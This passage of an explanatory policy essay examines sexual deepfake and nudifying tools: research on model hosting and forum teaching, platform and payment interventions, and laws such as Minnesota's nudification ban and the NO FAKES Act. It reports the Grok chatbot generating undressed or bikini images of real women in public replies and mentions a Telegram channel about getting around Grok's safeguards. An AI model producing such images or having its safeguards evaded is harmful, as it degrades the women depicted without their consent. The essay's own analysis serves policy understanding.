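Downloads are an uncertain measure of abuse. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words.

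According to the same study, making a new model of this kind can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes. The 15-minute figure comes from an online video tutorial, not a test with beginners, and the tutorial assumes a graphics card with far more memory than most laptops have.

### People who teach newcomers

A downloaded model is no use to someone who can't set up the software. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied where people get help by analysing 282,154 posts from a 4chan community devoted to sexual fakes and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all written between June and November 2025. People acting as teachers wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan posts. But among the few 4chan users who posted under a name, 71 began sharing fakes after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them (56.3%) had already exchanged posts with a teacher.

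This association doesn't show that the teaching caused the change. Keen users ask more questions and might have learned anyway. The study gives no comparable percentage for users who never started making images. With only 71 people in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 68%. Named users wrote only about 4% of the posts. The researchers suggest that 56.3% may be too low because some users started before the data begin, but those missing cases could move the percentage in either direction.

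The same data contain better evidence that lack of skill holds people back. The researchers' software labelled 17,702 posts as requests for an image, and only 62 of these received one in reply. The software missed some replies, and users may have sent pictures privately, but most people who asked probably got nothing. They had good reason to learn the method or use an app.

Both this study and the one by Hawkins and colleagues mainly cover software that generates images or digitally undresses people in them, not software that swaps faces. They are useful here because beginners face similar obstacles with face-swap software, but the studies' counts don't measure how many people make face swaps.

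### What a mass-market tool does

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results in the public comments. It produced more than 6,700 of these images an hour, according to a news analysis that Ding and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would have matched the 48,734 posts with pictures or videos that MrDeepfakes collected in about seven years in just over seven hours. The comparison is rough, because many of the Grok images showed bikinis rather than nudity and a single post can contain several pictures, but Grok was still far faster.

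Grok affected every factor in the formula. The users already had accounts and needed only to type a sentence, so nearly everyone willing to make the pictures could do so. Seeing others do it may have made more people willing. Each attempt took seconds. Because the pictures appeared in public comments, the woman and her followers could see them without anyone forwarding them.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted the chatbot Grok to paying subscribers. Journalists found that people could still use the same image model for free through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X. Thousands of people had also joined a Telegram channel about getting around Grok's safeguards. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

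A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, which nobody can do with a program people have already downloaded. That makes weak safeguards on a service like Grok harder to excuse. xAI now says its image tool has "rigorous protections" and has begun suing users it accuses of evading them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

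### The case for open code

In 2024 the code-hosting site GitHub invited comments on a proposed rule about deepfake tools. The developer who publishes DeepFaceLab on GitHub replied that removing such projects would drive developers underground and leave nothing to train detectors on. He said he would now offer his next improvement only to "VIP customers". The exchange is in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*.

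Detectors often miss fakes made with programs they weren't trained on, so researchers need access to the programs people actually use. But they could get it by sharing code among themselves, without a polished public version and a support forum for beginners. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, which is difficult, and a vetting scheme would suit universities and large companies better than students or small newsrooms.

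Film-makers have a similar argument, because the software that makes sexual fakes can also put an actor's face on a stunt double or disguise a witness, and a small production may not be able to afford a visual-effects company. One commenter on GitHub's proposal asked whether kitchen knives should be banned too. The comparison works for a general face-swapping program, but much less well for an app whose only function is to undress people.

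Open tools may also help the public learn that video is no longer reliable proof. This argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now. About 85% of Mehta and colleagues' participants had already heard of deepfakes, although students are probably better informed than most people. Awareness also gives politicians an excuse to deny genuine recordings.

Restricting face-swap tools can hinder beginners even if every expert keeps a copy. Beginners need working links, instructions and someone to answer questions, and a restriction can make those harder to find. The practical objection to any ban is that nobody can recall software such as DeepFaceLab from the computers it is already on, but old software gradually stops working on new machines.

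### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point to the burden on the people depicted. If the tools stay freely available, a woman has to find and report each new image after someone has made it. Preventing some of the images would leave her fewer to find and report, and would also stop some she would never have found.

Some tools have almost no legitimate use. Ding and colleagues note that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, couldn't produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Shutting down an app like that does little harm to film or research.

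Opponents reply that a developer can describe the tool as something else, and that general-purpose products such as Grok can produce the same images. A rule broad enough to cover every such product would also restrict a lot of lawful work. This is a serious objection to banning whole types of software, but it is weaker against rules on how a company advertises a tool or which safeguards it adds, because a nudifying app that can't advertise what it does will attract fewer customers.

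They also argue that users will move elsewhere. Many will, but a restriction can still help if some give up. In the invented example, suppose a ban removes the easy app, and half of the 890 newcomers find a replacement while the rest give up. The number of images falls by 37%, from 2,380 to 1,490, even though the ten enthusiasts make as many as before.

### Code and model hosts

GitHub adopted its rule after the comment period. The current version bars any project whose purpose is to make sexual images of people who haven't consented, or that encourages others to make them. GitHub looks at how a project is set up and advertised, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. General-purpose tools remain allowed. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* compares this approach with the company's policy on malicious software, which permits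 code for security research but not for active attacks.

DeepFaceLab was an early test of whether a code host would restrict face-swap tools. Its developer feared that GitHub would delete the project. GitHub replied that it wanted the code to stay public but would no longer let projects link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual sexual images. The developer later reported that support staff had told him to remove links to the MrDeepfakes forum, where many users went for technical help. He objected that the links led only to the discussion pages.

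So GitHub left the software alone and tried to stop people from getting from a general program to MrDeepfakes, where others taught its sexual use. That seems sensible if beginners depend on teachers. Nobody has measured whether it reduced abuse, and anyone who already knew about MrDeepfakes could still go there until it closed a year later.

Civitai went further in spring 2025 and banned all models of real people. Its earlier rules covered the pictures displayed on the site but not what a downloaded model could produce. Ding and colleagues cite a report by the news site 404 Media that users then copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, so the weakness there was enforcement.

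The 5,000 copies equal only about a seventh of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though people moved others to places that are harder to search. Medeiros and colleagues found guides on 4chan with links to 156 models of 141 female celebrities. Mentions of such resources on the forum rose briefly in July and August, but this was at least two months after the ban, so it is unclear whether the two are connected. One user complained that people had had to make their own models since the ban and that he couldn't find any for two celebrities he wanted. A single complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the ban having moved some of the activity and prevented some of it.

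### App stores, search engines and payments

Companies that don't create fakes can still make them harder to get. Most of the evidence in this table comes from Ding and colleagues' review, and the last row comes from Medeiros and colleagues.

| Where to intervene | Evidence that it matters | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple and Google removed dozens of nudifying apps after press coverage | Websites and bots in messaging apps |
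| Search engines | 99.69% of Google searches for a public figure's name plus "deepfake" showed a deepfake pornography site on the first page | Links in forums and advertisements |
| Payment companies | Nudifying apps earn an estimated $36 million or more | Cryptocurrency |
| Hosting and sign-in services | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudifying sites, and 53 let users sign in with Google | Less careful providers |
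| Referral rewards | Reddit mentions of the leading app fell after it said it could cancel users' credits | Rival apps with their own rewards |

In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the main search engines to steer people away from these tools, and asked six payment companies to stop serving the tools' sellers. Search engines could deter beginners in particular, since enthusiasts already know where to look. Payment companies have more influence over the apps, because an app's owner has little reason to keep it running if it can't collect money.

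Two thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned a nudifying app posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. In October 2025 the operator of the most-mentioned app reserved the right to end its rewards and cancel credits. Mentions then dropped sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps, but the drop suggests the rewards had driven much of the promotion.

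All these measures depend on the toolmaker needing customers. They do little to stop someone who runs free face-swapping software on their own computer, because that person doesn't need an app store or payment service. Closing one large site may not be enough either, since sexual deepfakes continued to increase elsewhere after MrDeepfakes lost its service provider.

### Laws against the tools

Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on synthetic sexual images and found that only five explicitly deal with technology companies. The rest deal with the people who make, request or share the images. Of the five, Tennessee's law applies to software designed to create the prohibited material, while Arkansas's applies to image-generation technology that someone has used to create it, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. An unused nudifying app might therefore break the law in Tennessee but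 not in Arkansas.

Minnesota passed a broader ban in May 2026. It bars websites, apps and other services from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, meaning to add a realistic intimate body part that the original doesn't show. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one House member supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

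xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the right to free speech. The US Justice Department supported the company, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to challenge it and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

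The free-speech argument is stronger than xAI's record might suggest. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both Grok and nudifying apps but calls the law badly drafted. He compares it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's highest court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. That earlier law covered only people who deliberately shared an image without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for medical, scientific and journalistic purposes.

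The main prohibition in the new law doesn't mention consent, so it could cover an artist working with a willing model. Adding a consent exception would probably help in court, but services can't tell from a photograph whether an adult has agreed. They would have to ask for proof, and many would find it simpler to block such images entirely. A duty to have reasonable safeguards, as in Arkansas, seems a better compromise, because a court can judge what a company did to prevent abuse without holding it responsible for every user who gets past its filters.

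Minnesota's ban also fits face swaps poorly. In a sexual face swap, the intimate body parts come from real footage. The operator of a face-swapping service could argue that it added only a face, and the outcome might depend on which picture a court treats as the original. Lawmakers who want to cover both kinds of fake should describe the finished image instead of how the software made it.

### The NO FAKES Act

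The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right over their own voice and likeness. People could sue over unauthorised deepfakes, and platforms would have to remove them. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it isn't limited to sexual images, so it could also help someone whose face appears in a false advertisement.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). A few senators had free-speech concerns but believed they could resolve them before a full vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it in the Senate, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If the bill doesn't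 pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
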